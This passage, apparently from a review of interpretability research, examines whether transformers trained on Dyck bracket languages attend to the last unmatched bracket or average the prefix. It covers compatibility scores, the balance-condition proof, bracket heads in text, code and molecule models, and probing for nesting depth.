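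The version without the start token also failed earlier, with most first mistakes between positions 25 and 75, compared with after position 80 for the version with it. On Dyck-2, accuracy without the start token fell from about 38% at depth 10 to zero beyond depth 20, while accuracy with it fell from about 94% to about 72% between those depths.

In the models with a start token, the second layer's attention was almost hard. Each symbol attended to a single position, either the last unmatched opening bracket or the start token. In the string `( [ ( [ ] ) ] )`, one of the four heads followed this pattern throughout, and the final bracket, which empties the stack, attended to the start token. The head that Yao and colleagues later built by hand behaves the same way, and Friedman and colleagues found a similar resemblance in their trained models.

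### Measuring compatibility with a stack

To measure how common the pattern is, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a score called compatibility. It compares the second layer's attention with the stack top at each closing bracket:

1. Run an ordinary stack over the string. At each closing bracket, pop the stack and note the position of the bracket now on top.
2. Skip any closing bracket that empties the stack. This keeps the comparison fair, because a model without a start token has nothing suitable to attend to there.
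3. Find the position that receives the most attention from each remaining closing bracket.
4. Call the string compatible if a head picks the correct position every time.

The published code is slightly stricter than this description, because it also requires opening brackets to attend to themselves.

We can apply the score to `( [ ] [ ( ) ] )`, the completed version of the running example. The table compares the correct targets with those of two simple heads that do not track the stack:

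| Closing bracket | Correct target | Head that always picks the first bracket | Head that picks the latest opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3, `]` | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Position 6, `)` | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Position 7, `]` | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Position 8, `)` | skipped | – | – |

Neither head is compatible, although the first attends to the correct position two times out of three. A compatible head must skip the matched pairs at positions 2–3 and 5–6 but still attend to position 4.

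Compatibility depends only on which position gets the most attention, not on how much it gets. A head that puts 30% of its attention on the correct bracket passes if every other position gets less. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of stack-like attention than the nearly hard attention maps.

A low score can also be misleading, because a single wrong target makes the whole string incompatible. A string of 44 symbols has 22 closing brackets, of which perhaps 20 count. If a head picked the correct position 80% of the time and its errors were independent, only about 1% of such strings would be compatible.

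With the start token, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths and stayed high on longer strings. Without it, compatibility on Dyck-2 was almost zero, even at lengths of 40 to 50, where the model's predictions were close to perfect. That model must have predicted the right closing brackets in some other way, so good predictions do not imply that a model attends to the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues later studied this directly.

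### Why the start token matters

Ebrahimi and colleagues say the start token helps because it serves as the top of the stack when the stack is empty, which lets the model learn when a string may end.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Compatibility excludes positions where the stack is empty, but the model without a start token scored almost zero, so the start token must also affect how a model handles the other positions.

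One possible reason, based on the hand-built networks, is that a network needs a start token or a position encoding to recover the depth from an average. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention no position encoding, so their models may have depended on the start token for this.

The results for Dyck-1 fit this account, because a Dyck-1 generator can use the average directly. The model without a start token handled Dyck-1 almost perfectly but failed on Dyck-2, which requires finding a particular bracket.

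Adding bracket types raised the accuracy of the model without a start token at the shorter test lengths, from 14.52% on Dyck-2 to 42.94% on Dyck-4. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that transformers benefit from training strings that use only some of the types, which are in effect examples from simpler languages. Another possible explanation is that with more types, a string is less likely to begin with two identical opening brackets. Hayakawa and Sato proved that a network without a start token can generate strings whose first two symbols differ. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

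The start token did not help an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, in the same experiment. The LSTM's accuracy on Dyck-2 at the shorter test lengths fell from 88.30% to 87.00%. This makes it more likely that the token helps transformers because of how attention works, and not just because it marks where a string begins.

### Why a correlation is not enough

In all the models with a start token, the correlation between compatibility and accuracy across lengths from 50 to 100 was about 0.9 or higher. We would expect this whether or not the models relied on the pattern.

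Longer strings are harder in several ways, and any two measures that fall steadily with length will correlate strongly. For example, errors in the first layer's depth count could misdirect the second layer's attention and also disrupt a separate computation that produces the answer. Compatibility and accuracy would then fall together even if the model didn't use what the stack-like head retrieved.

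A better comparison would hold length fixed and check whether the model fails on the same strings, and at the same positions, where its attention goes wrong. Even if it does, both errors could have a shared cause. The direct test is to block attention from a position to the last unmatched bracket and see whether the prediction changes, as Sharma and colleagues did in 2026.

### Bracket heads in models of ordinary text

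Models trained on ordinary text also develop heads for closing brackets. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found three such heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. They identified the heads by ablation, separately from the paper's main subject, a measure of how complex each part of a network is.

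For each head, they replaced its output with its average and found the 1,000 tokens in a large sample whose prediction worsened most. They then counted how many of these predictions involved closing a bracket around correctly nested text. They defined brackets broadly, including quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor".

| Head | Share of its most affected predictions that close a bracket | Main role | Attention |
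|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, head 1:5 | 98% | brackets, quotation marks and other symbols | mostly on the matching opening token |
| Second layer, head 1:3 | 43.2% | word pairs such as "neither … nor" | mostly on the matching opening token |
| First layer, head 0:7 | 23.4% | support for head 1:5 | spread out |

The attention patterns are useful evidence because the classification did not require a head to attend to the matching token. But the percentages cover only the predictions that each head affected most, so they do not measure how reliably a head attends to the correct bracket in general.

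Wang and colleagues also tested nesting, using artificial sentences with parentheses. Ablating head 1:5 sharply increased the prediction error. They then ablated a group of first-layer heads, including 0:7, but only in the input to head 1:5. By the end of training, this increased the error on nested parentheses but made little difference on unnested ones. Head 1:5 therefore seems to depend on information from the first layer to handle nesting.

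This two-step arrangement resembles the depth-counting generator, and head 0:7 spreads out its attention as a head would need to for counting. But nobody has shown that head 0:7 passes on a depth, and this model cannot carry out all the steps of the hand-built network because it has no feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examined a single prediction in more detail, using a four-layer text model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into small pieces. After `< u , v`, the model gave `>` a probability of 0.547.

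Information about the opening bracket reached the last position in stages. In the second layer, it travelled partly through general-purpose attention to recent tokens. This helped to trigger a more specific query in the third layer, which matched keys on opening brackets and other opening delimiters. Removing the third layer's attention output at the last position had these effects:

| Next symbol | Probability before | Probability after |
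|---|---|---|
| `>` | 0.547 | 0.020 |
| `)` | 0.079 | 0.279 |
| `]` | 0.015 | 0.075 |

The model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer predict which type, so this attention layer carries the type information that the top of a stack would supply. However, the prompt contains only one bracket, so a head that always attended to the latest opening bracket would produce the same result. Only a prompt with a matched pair after the unmatched bracket, such as `< u ( v ) w`, could distinguish this from attention to the last unmatched bracket.

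### Pointing and counting in code models

Code models use attention both to find an opening symbol and to count. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found an example of each. They trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, which left few enough connections for a person to trace.

One model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feed-forward block computed two numbers for each token, one for whether it was a quotation mark and one for whether it was single or double. A later head used the first number as its key and the second as its value, so the last position attended to the opening mark and copied its type. This is a simple version of looking up the top of a stack. It needs no depth term because the task has only one open quotation mark.

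In another task, the transformer had to decide whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a later head used that average to determine whether the list was nested, so no head had to find the last unmatched bracket.

The network did not undo the division by length, so its estimate of depth weakened as the list grew. If the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single opening bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

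Larger code models contain many heads that help close parentheses, but some are much more reliable than others. Rai and colleagues tested each head by converting its output directly into scores for one, two, three or four closing parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, one of the 1,024 heads was almost perfect on all four tasks, while the full model averaged 96%. No other head reached 70% on more than two tasks.

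This head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open, and another fairly reliable head attended to an open parenthesis itself. But the test prompts, such as `print(str(str(123`, contain no matched pairs in the code to be completed, so they don't test whether either head would skip a pair that had already closed.

Heads with similar attention patterns can also promote different answers, so an attention map alone doesn't show what a head does with the information it gathers. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) compares the same CodeLlama head with one in an earlier layer. Both attend to function names in a way that tracks which parentheses have closed. The more reliable head promotes the correct number of closing parentheses, but the other always promotes two, which helps when two are needed and hurts when the answer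 is three or four.

### When attention and effect come apart

SMILES strings, which represent molecules as lines of text, allow a clearer comparison between where a head attends and how much it matters. Parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits mark where a ring opens and closes. Software can check whether a generated string describes a possible molecule.

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, measured how much attention each head gave from a closing symbol to its own partner. They then removed heads one at a time and counted how many generated molecules were still valid:

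| Head removed | Task | Attention on the matching opener | Valid molecules after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2H3 | parentheses | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| L2H7 | ring digits | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| L1H2 | ring digits | 3.3% | 25.4% |
| Random heads, average | – | – | 90.3% |

The head that attends most strongly to the matching parenthesis also matters for validity. But the head that matters most for ring digits hardly attends to the matching digit, so a search based only on attention maps would have missed it.

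The effect of removing a head can differ between models. In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained two versions of a small SMILES model that applies the same block of weights eight times. In the larger version, removing one head during the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In the smaller version, the effect was weaker and less concentrated in one head.

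They conclude that bracket matching in the larger model depends on this head. But when they removed the entire first pass, including the head, bracket errors did not rise, so later passes can evidently match brackets without it. Removing only the head may therefore cause errors because the rest of the first pass then produces a faulty result, not because the model loses information that only the head could supply.

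### A large language model on bracket strings

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the pretrained language model Pythia-1B on strings from Dyck-(4,16) without training it further. Where a closing bracket came next, the model ranked the correct one first among all tokens about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often permitted too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

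Several heads helped supply the bracket type, and Ji and colleagues examined one of them, L14H1, in detail. Removing the part of its output that distinguishes the four closing brackets lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, so the head affects the answer. But L14H1 attended most to the matching opening bracket in only 17.57% of cases, averaged over distances of 2 to 24 tokens. This is far from the nearly hard attention in the small models trained only on brackets.

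The head still responds to what is at the matching position, not just to where it is. When Ji and colleagues used only the part of the attention score that encodes relative position, the matching bracket ranked first in 0.041% of cases. When they used only the rest of the score, it ranked first in 15.27% of cases, close to the result with the full score.

They also replaced the key at the matching position with one from the same position in another string, where the opening bracket had a different type. Average attention to that position fell from 18.3% to 6.3%. In the hand-built generator, changing only the type would have no effect, because the key contains only depth, position and openness. But a key from another string can differ in depth as well as type, so the experiment does not show which one the head responds to.

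## Must a correct model attend to the last unmatched bracket?

A transformer can predict every closing bracket correctly without attending to the last unmatched bracket. It can average over the whole prefix instead, as long as matched brackets cancel and leave only the unmatched ones. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for bounded Dyck languages. In its experiments, transformers trained on such strings usually did not have stack-like attention.

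### A first layer that passes on only type and depth

The argument concerns two-layer transformers with what Wen and colleagues call a minimal first layer, whose output vector for each bracket depends only on the bracket's symbol and depth. The first layer that Yao and colleagues built is close to minimal, but its output also includes the position i/n.

Without positional encodings, fully stack-like attention is impossible. The strings `( ( ) [ ( )` and `( [ ] ( ( )` both end in a round closing bracket at depth 2, and both contain one round and one square opening bracket at depth 2. The last unmatched bracket is square in the first string and round in the second. The second layer's scores depend only on symbol and depth, so the head favors the same type in both strings and is wrong in one of them. A correct network of this kind has to find the last unmatched bracket's type in another way.

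Relaxing the assumption only adds solutions, because a network with position information doesn't have to use it. The claim that other solutions exist therefore still holds without the assumption, but the proof below that matched pairs must cancel applies only under it.

### The balance condition

Let y be the current bracket and x any bracket in the prefix. Write s(x, y) for the attention score and v(x) for the value vector after subtracting its mean. The contribution of x to the second layer's attention output is then

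exp(s(x, y)) · v(x)

Softmax also divides every contribution by the same total, but layer normalization follows immediately and cancels this factor.

The balance condition requires the two halves of every matched pair to cancel. If a is an opening bracket and b is its partner, then for every closing bracket y that leaves something on the stack,

exp(s(a, y)) · v(a) + exp(s(b, y)) · v(b) = 0

The two value vectors must therefore point in opposite directions. Taking logarithms of their lengths gives a condition on the scores:

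s(a, y) − s(b, y) = ln( ‖v(b)‖ / ‖v(a)‖ )

The right-hand side does not contain y, so the difference between the two scores must be the same for every current bracket. For example, if v(b) is twice as long as v(a), the opening bracket must always receive twice as much attention as its partner.

This leaves a lot of freedom, because the two scores can rise and fall together. A head can favor round brackets, favor brackets at one depth, or favor none. Wen and colleagues prove that a correct network exists for any such choice of scores if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the last feed-forward network is large enough.

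### Why matched pairs must cancel

The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a prefix. Suppose that some pair does not cancel, and leaves a nonzero vector w.

1. Take two prefixes that end in the same closing bracket at the same depth but have different types on top of the stack. Call their attention outputs before normalization v₁ and v₂.
2. Insert β copies of the pair into each prefix, at a point where the depth allows it. The correct next symbols do not change. The minimal first layer also keeps the vectors of all the other brackets the same, so the outputs become v₁ + βw and v₂ + βw.
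3. Normalization scales both outputs to length 1. As β grows, both approach w/‖w‖.
4. The rest of the network is continuous, so its two predictions also approach each other. But the correct predictions differ by a fixed amount, so the network must be wrong on a long enough string.

The table shows how quickly the difference disappears if v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1, 0) and w = (0, 0.1):

| Inserted pairs β | Distance between the normalized outputs |
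|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

Exact cancellation is necessary only if the network predicts optimally at every length, every bracket has a nonzero value vector, and the normalization lacks the small constant that practical versions add.

Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for strings of a fixed length N, in which the remainder from one pair, relative to the output for a short prefix, can be at most a constant divided by N. If each remainder is 2%, the remainders from the 13 pairs that fit into a string of 27 symbols add up to at most 26% of the useful signal, which may be harmless. In a string of 450 symbols, the remainders from 225 pairs can add up to 4.5 times the signal.

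The approximate theorem does not formally cover the trained models described below. It requires N to be greater than 8D, or 32 when the depth bound D is 4, and the models' training strings were shorter than that. It also requires an extremely small loss. For two bracket types, the maximum allowed loss shrinks at least as fast as (1/16)^N.

### Finding the stack top in an average

Uniform attention satisfies the condition on the scores because all the scores are equal. The value vectors of two matching brackets then only need to have the same length and opposite directions.

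We can build such vectors by adding 1 to the depth of each closing bracket, as Yang and colleagues do, so that partners share the same level. The value vector has a separate entry for each combination of type and level, with +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The start token contributes nothing.

For `( ( ) [ ( )`, the contributions are:

| Entry | 1 `(` | 2 `(` | 3 `)` | 4 `[` | 5 `(` | 6 `)` | Sum |
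|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| round, level 1 | +1 | | | | | | 1 |
| round, level 2 | | +1 | −1 | | | | 0 |
| square, level 2 | | | | +1 | | | 1 |
| round, level 3 | | | | | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The sum contains a 1 for each unmatched bracket and a 0 everywhere else. Uniform attention divides it by 7, the number of tokens including the start token, and normalization turns each 1/7 into 1/√2, or about 0.71. (Subtracting the mean is harmless if the directions are chosen suitably.) The current depth is 2, and the only nonzero entry at level 2 is the square one, so the next closing bracket must be square. For `( [ ] ( ( )`, the same calculation leaves a round bracket at level 2.

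The average therefore holds the entire stack, whereas a stack-like head retrieves only the top. The counting recognizer that Altabaa and colleagues described uses similar counts for each bracket type and level.

The first layer can also use uniform attention, since averaging is enough to compute depth. Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate strings of any length from a bounded Dyck language. It needs a causal mask but no position encoding. It also needs a start token, because without one, repeating a prefix would leave the average unchanged.

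They also checked that training can find such a solution. Models whose attention scores they fixed at zero reached more than 99% accuracy.

### What the later feed-forward network must do

With uniform attention, the second layer's feed-forward network has to select the stack top. It receives the normalized average and the current bracket's vector, which gives the current type and depth. After a closing bracket that leaves the stack non-empty, the network must find the type stored at the level equal to the current depth.

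It first converts the entries at each level l into a type number z_l, such as 1 for round, 2 for square and 0 for an empty level. If no type number exceeds M, the following formula selects the number at level d:

Σ_l [ max(z_l + M(d − l), 0) − max(z_l + M(d − l − 1), 0) ] − M(d − 1)

Each level below d contributes M, which the last term removes, and levels above d contribute nothing. In the example, the type numbers are 1, 2 and 0, with d = 2 and M = 2. The three levels contribute 2, 2 and 0. Their sum is 4, and subtracting the last term, 2, leaves 2, the type number for square brackets.

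Wen and colleagues use a six-layer feed-forward network of width O(k²D²), and say that this could probably be improved. Four layers compute the current symbol, the depth and the type of the bracket on top of the stack, and two more turn these into probabilities. Hayakawa and Sato's network, which attends to that bracket, needs a width of only O(log k).

The position of the normalization matters too. The network above normalizes the attention output before adding the current bracket's vector. Without this normalization, each unmatched bracket would contribute only about 0.001 after 1,000 symbols. Wen and colleagues note that their sufficiency proof fails for the standard GPT layer they consider, which adds the two vectors before normalizing. In that layer, the attention output becomes negligible relative to the current bracket's vector as the string grows.

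Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, studied the same dilution in a task where a model must name the symbols missing from its input. They then trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(8,10) with several arrangements of normalization. Models with normalization after a block's update gave more accurate next-symbol probabilities on strings longer than those in training. This fits the averaging account, but normalization could equally help a head that attends to the stack top but gives it too little weight.

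### How much trained models vary

To test whether training finds the other solutions that were proved to exist, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head and a width of 50 on strings from Dyck-(2,4) shorter than 28 symbols. Every model predicted the right closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Most of the second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like, and they differed between models that started from different random weights.

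To measure the differences, they took the attention weights of two models on the same string, subtracted them, and added up the squares. Two identical patterns score 0. A single position adds 2 if the models put all their attention on different symbols there. The table gives the average over 40 random starts on one test prefix that contained both bracket types at every depth:

| Models | Attention variation |
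|---|---|
| Standard first layer, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard first layer, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard models' attention patterns differed from one another almost as much as random patterns did. Wen and colleagues suggest that the fixed first layer constrains training enough to make the patterns similar. A strictly minimal first layer rules out stack-like attention, so similar patterns need not be stack-like. Changing the learning rate, or the way the fixed layer encoded bracket type and depth, also produced different patterns.

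The comparison with random patterns needs care because random patterns spread their attention widely, so two of them differ by at most about a third at any one position. Models with sharp but conflicting attention can easily score higher. In further experiments with two or three bracket types and a depth bound of 4 or 8, the second layers of two-layer models scored between 7.0 and 9.3, against a random baseline of 3.33. The first layers scored below 0.2, so their attention was nearly the same in every model.

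The measure also includes positions with opening brackets, where the stack top is the current symbol and the head doesn't need to retrieve an earlier bracket. Some of the variation may therefore not affect the predictions. A score restricted to closing brackets, like the compatibility score, would test stack-like attention more directly.

### Training for balance

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. For models with a fixed minimal first layer, Wen and colleagues calculated the average remainder left by a matched pair, relative to the useful signal. Models with larger remainders tended to be less accurate on the long strings, as the balance condition predicts.

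They then added a regularizer, an extra penalty during training. It works as follows:

1. Take a training string and record the model's predictions for each position.
2. Put a block of nested matched pairs, such as `( [ ] )`, in front of the string. The number of pairs is random, from 1 to D.
3. Penalize the squared difference between the old and new predictions for the original string.

A perfectly balanced model would have no penalty, because the extra pairs would change nothing. The regularizer reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings.

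This supports the theory but does not isolate balance as the cause. The regularizer also trains the model on longer strings and directly trains it to ignore a matched block, which could help for reasons other than balance. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment on prefixes with brackets still open, the regularizer helped again, but imbalance no longer predicted which models would do well on long strings.

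### Why other studies found stack-like attention

All the models in this table have two layers and predict the next symbol:

| Study | Language | Heads | Width | Position information | Training strings | Stack-like attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 1 to 4 types, no depth bound | 4 | 256 | start token | 32,000, lengths 2–50 | yes |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | the same | 4 | 256 | no start token | the same | almost none on Dyck-2 |
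| Friedman and colleagues | Dyck-(20,10) | 1 | 32 | learned position encoding | 200,000 | yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Dyck-(20,10) | 1 | 16–64 | learned position encoding | 10,000, mean length 146.5 | yes, apart from one unusual run |
| Wen and colleagues | Dyck-(2,4) | 1 | 50 | start token, with or without position encoding | lengths under 28 | usually not |

Neither the number of heads nor a narrow network can explain the difference by itself, because two of the studies that found stack-like attention used a single head and widths similar to the one Wen and colleagues used. A start token isn't enough to produce the pattern either, since the models Wen and colleagues trained had one and most still did not develop it.

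Models may be less likely to learn averaging as the number of bracket types and levels grows. The simple version above needs a separate entry for each combination of type and level, so it needs 8 entries for Dyck-(2,4) and 200 for Dyck-(20,10). Eight entries fit easily into a width of 50, but 200 do not fit into a width of 64 without overlapping. Attending to the stack top avoids this problem. However, the Dyck-2 models with a start token also learned stack-like attention, even though averaging would have needed at most 50 entries and their width was 256.

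Another conjecture is that training on longer strings may lead a model to learn either exact cancellation or a sharp lookup. Strings shorter than 28 symbols contain few matched pairs, so a model can leave small remainders without making many mistakes, but in longer strings these remainders cause more mistakes.

These studies cannot settle the question, because they differ in several ways at once and measured attention differently. A direct test would vary only the number of bracket types, the depth or the training length between models, and score each model's attention against the last unmatched bracket.

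### What follows for interpretability

Wen and colleagues criticize what they call myopic methods, which try to explain a model from a single component, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix. They also prove that a large enough random transformer very probably contains a close approximation of any given smaller one, which we can obtain by setting some of the larger model's weights to zero. Two networks can therefore share a chosen weight matrix and still behave differently.

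An attention pattern that looks meaningful can also mislead. In a four-layer transformer trained only to copy bracket strings, some heads attended mostly to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't explain how the network copies, since it can do so by carrying each symbol forward in its residual stream.

They say their results do not rule out interpretable attention patterns, though the results suggest that such patterns may be uncommon. Their theorems show which solutions exist, but not which ones training favors. They also say their findings do not contradict research that traces how a particular model's components work together.

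## Can nesting depth and the stack be read from a trained model's activations?

Models that solve the same task can have different attention patterns, so researchers also examine their activation vectors. They train a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity, such as depth, from the vector at one position. Probes recover counts of open brackets quite reliably, but there is much less evidence that any single vector holds the types of all the unmatched brackets.

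### Training and checking a probe

To train a probe, researchers leave the network unchanged, run it on many strings, and save the vector h at each position together with the true depth. They fit the probe to some of these pairs and test it on the rest. The main choices are:

- A linear classifier computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each possible depth. Its score is its accuracy.
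- A linear regression computes a single number, w·h + b. Its usual scores are the correlation with the true depth and R², the share of the variation in depth that it explains.
- A nonlinear probe adds feed-forward layers to either of these.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a high R². If a regression predicted 3, 5, 7 and 9 for depths 0, 1, 2 and 3, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the true depths, but its R² would be far below zero.

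A powerful probe may succeed by learning the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe on that control task, which a probe can only learn by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

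| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorize nearly all the random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity means we cannot tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure. It does not prove that a property is missing.

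*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The problem is worse for brackets, because Dyck-1 has only two symbols and memorizing two labels is trivial.

Bracket studies therefore randomize the depth labels separately at each position. No probe, however powerful, can predict such labels on new strings, so this control mainly measures chance accuracy. It does not test whether the probe did part of the calculation itself.

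Position also complicates probing. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones, and a probe that could read only the position could rule out half the depths. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling the real labels only among vectors from the same position. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn whatever can be predicted from position, so selectivity measures only what the real probe learns beyond that.

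Running the same probe on an untrained network is also useful. Attention with small random weights is close to uniform, so even an untrained head roughly averages the prefix, and this average carries some information about depth.

### What the hand-built networks predict

In the generator that Yao and colleagues built, the first attention layer outputs d_i/i. No probe can recover the depth from this number alone, because positions 3 and 6 of the running example have depths 1 and 2 but the same value, 1/3.

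If the vector also contains 1/i, a linear classifier can recover the depth exactly. It gives each possible depth c the score

c · (d_i/i) − (c²/2) · (1/i) = [ d_i² − (d_i − c)² ] / (2i)

The left side is linear in the two numbers in the vector, and the right side is largest when c equals d_i. For the two positions with the same average, the scores are:

| Position | d_i/i | 1/i | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
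|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The correct depth beats its neighbors by 1/(2i), so the classifier needs larger weights as the string gets longer.

A linear regression on the same two numbers fails, because the depth is their ratio. Only one such regression is correct at positions 1, 6 and 7 of the example:

1 + 6 · (d_i/i) − 6 · (1/i)

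At position 2, where the depth is 2, the regression predicts 4. A regression can therefore score poorly even when the vector determines the depth exactly.

The difference is much smaller after the network has converted the ratio into a depth vector (cos θ, sin θ). A classifier is still exact, since comparing the vector with each of the D + 1 possible ones is a linear operation. A regression can only approximate the depth, because the vectors lie on a curve. If we fit it with equal weight on every depth, its largest error is about 0.07 for D = 3 and 0.38 for D = 10, so rounding gives the correct depth.

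Friedman and colleagues describe a version of the construction that uses orthogonal depth vectors. With these vectors, both kinds of probe are exact if their training data contains every depth.

The constructions also make different predictions about the stack. In the lookup network, the second layer retrieves only the type of the bracket on top of the stack. At position 6 of the example, the stack is `( [`, and the head retrieves the square bracket's type. The round bracket's type stays in the vector at position 1, from which it can be retrieved once that bracket is on top again.

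In the averaging network that Wen and colleagues described, one vector holds the whole stack, with a separate entry for each combination of bracket type and nesting level. A linear classifier could read the bracket type at level 1 by comparing that level's round and square entries.

A probe for types below the stack top could therefore help distinguish the two solutions. It should score near chance on a lookup network and near 100% on an averaging network. The test should use only closing brackets that leave at least two brackets open, because the symbol at an opening bracket already shows the type of the stack top. An intermediate score would be hard to interpret, since a trained first layer might pass on some type information that the model doesn't need.

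### Counts in one-layer models

The clearest evidence for the d_i/i prediction comes from reading the attention output directly, without a probe. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on Shuffle-2, the language in which round and square brackets each balance separately but may cross. In the smallest model that worked well on long strings, different entries of the attention output tracked the depth-to-length ratio of different bracket types, with a correlation of about 0.99. This model's attention was uniform, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes, as in the hand-built network.

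Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, asked whether probes could recover the counts themselves. They trained one-layer, four-head transformers on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6, where the number is how many bracket types the language has. After each symbol, the model had to predict which symbols could come next.

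The probes were classifiers ranging from linear to six layers deep. Each received the layer's output at one position and predicted the depth of one bracket type, so Shuffle-6 needed six probes. They were trained on 8,000 samples and validated on another 2,000, all with lengths between 2 and 50. Even linear probes had high accuracy, while control probes trained on randomized labels stayed near chance.

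Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists some of the selectivities for linear probes:

| Language | Bracket type probed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | the only one | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | first | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | first | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | second | 85.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues found that probe accuracy also rises with the number of bracket types, and they suggest this is because each count then changes less often. In Dyck-1 the depth changes at every symbol, while in Shuffle-6 each count changes at about one symbol in six. It is unclear why less frequent changes would help a probe that receives one position at a time.

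A simpler explanation is that the counts are smaller, so the probe has fewer likely answers to distinguish. A Dyck-1 string of 50 symbols can reach depth 25. If six types share 50 symbols equally, each type has only about four pairs, so its count usually lies between 0 and 4.

The control probe's accuracy also seems too low for such a small range of counts. A selectivity of 85.8% means that the control probe was right at most 14.2% of the time. But if a count is usually one of five values, always guessing the most common one should be right at least about 20% of the time, and a control probe trained on shuffled labels would learn to do this. The randomization therefore probably also changed how often each label occurred, which makes chance look lower than it is. Comparing the real probe with a baseline that always guesses the most common count would be fairer, and it might remove some of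 the rise in the table.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested their method on a transformer known to track depth. They used a tool called Tracr to convert a Dyck-1 program by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav into network weights without any training. The program was written in RASP, a language for describing transformer computations. Both classification and regression probes recovered the depth from this network.

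This check shows that the probes can find a depth count when there is one. It does not test whether a probe can also extract a count that the model never computes. This is plausible here because generating Dyck-1 only requires distinguishing zero depth from nonzero depth. The generator's output could still contain both d_i/i and information about position, since these models had position encodings. A probe could then combine the two into a count. Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that the models use the counts.

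### Why counts are not a stack

Tiwari and colleagues describe Shuffle-k as a set of k stacks, one for each bracket type. Each stack is equivalent to a counter, because it holds only one kind of item and its height is the only information it carries.

Counters don't record the order in which brackets were opened, which a model of Dyck-2 has to track. For example, the prefixes `( [` and `[ (` both have one round and one square bracket open. In Dyck-2, the square bracket must close first in `( [`, and the round one must close first in `[ (`. In Shuffle-2, either bracket may close next, so the two prefixes allow exactly the same continuations and a model doesn't need to track the order.

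The difference grows quickly with depth. With m brackets open, there are k^m possible stacks but only C(m + k − 1, k − 1) possible sets of counts, where C is the number of combinations:

| Bracket types k | Open brackets m | Possible sets of counts | Possible stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 5 | 252 | 7,776 |

The probes on Shuffle languages therefore show that one-layer transformers encode several counts at once. Even when all six probes succeed, they are not evidence for a stack of bracket types.

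### Evidence from nested brackets and grammars

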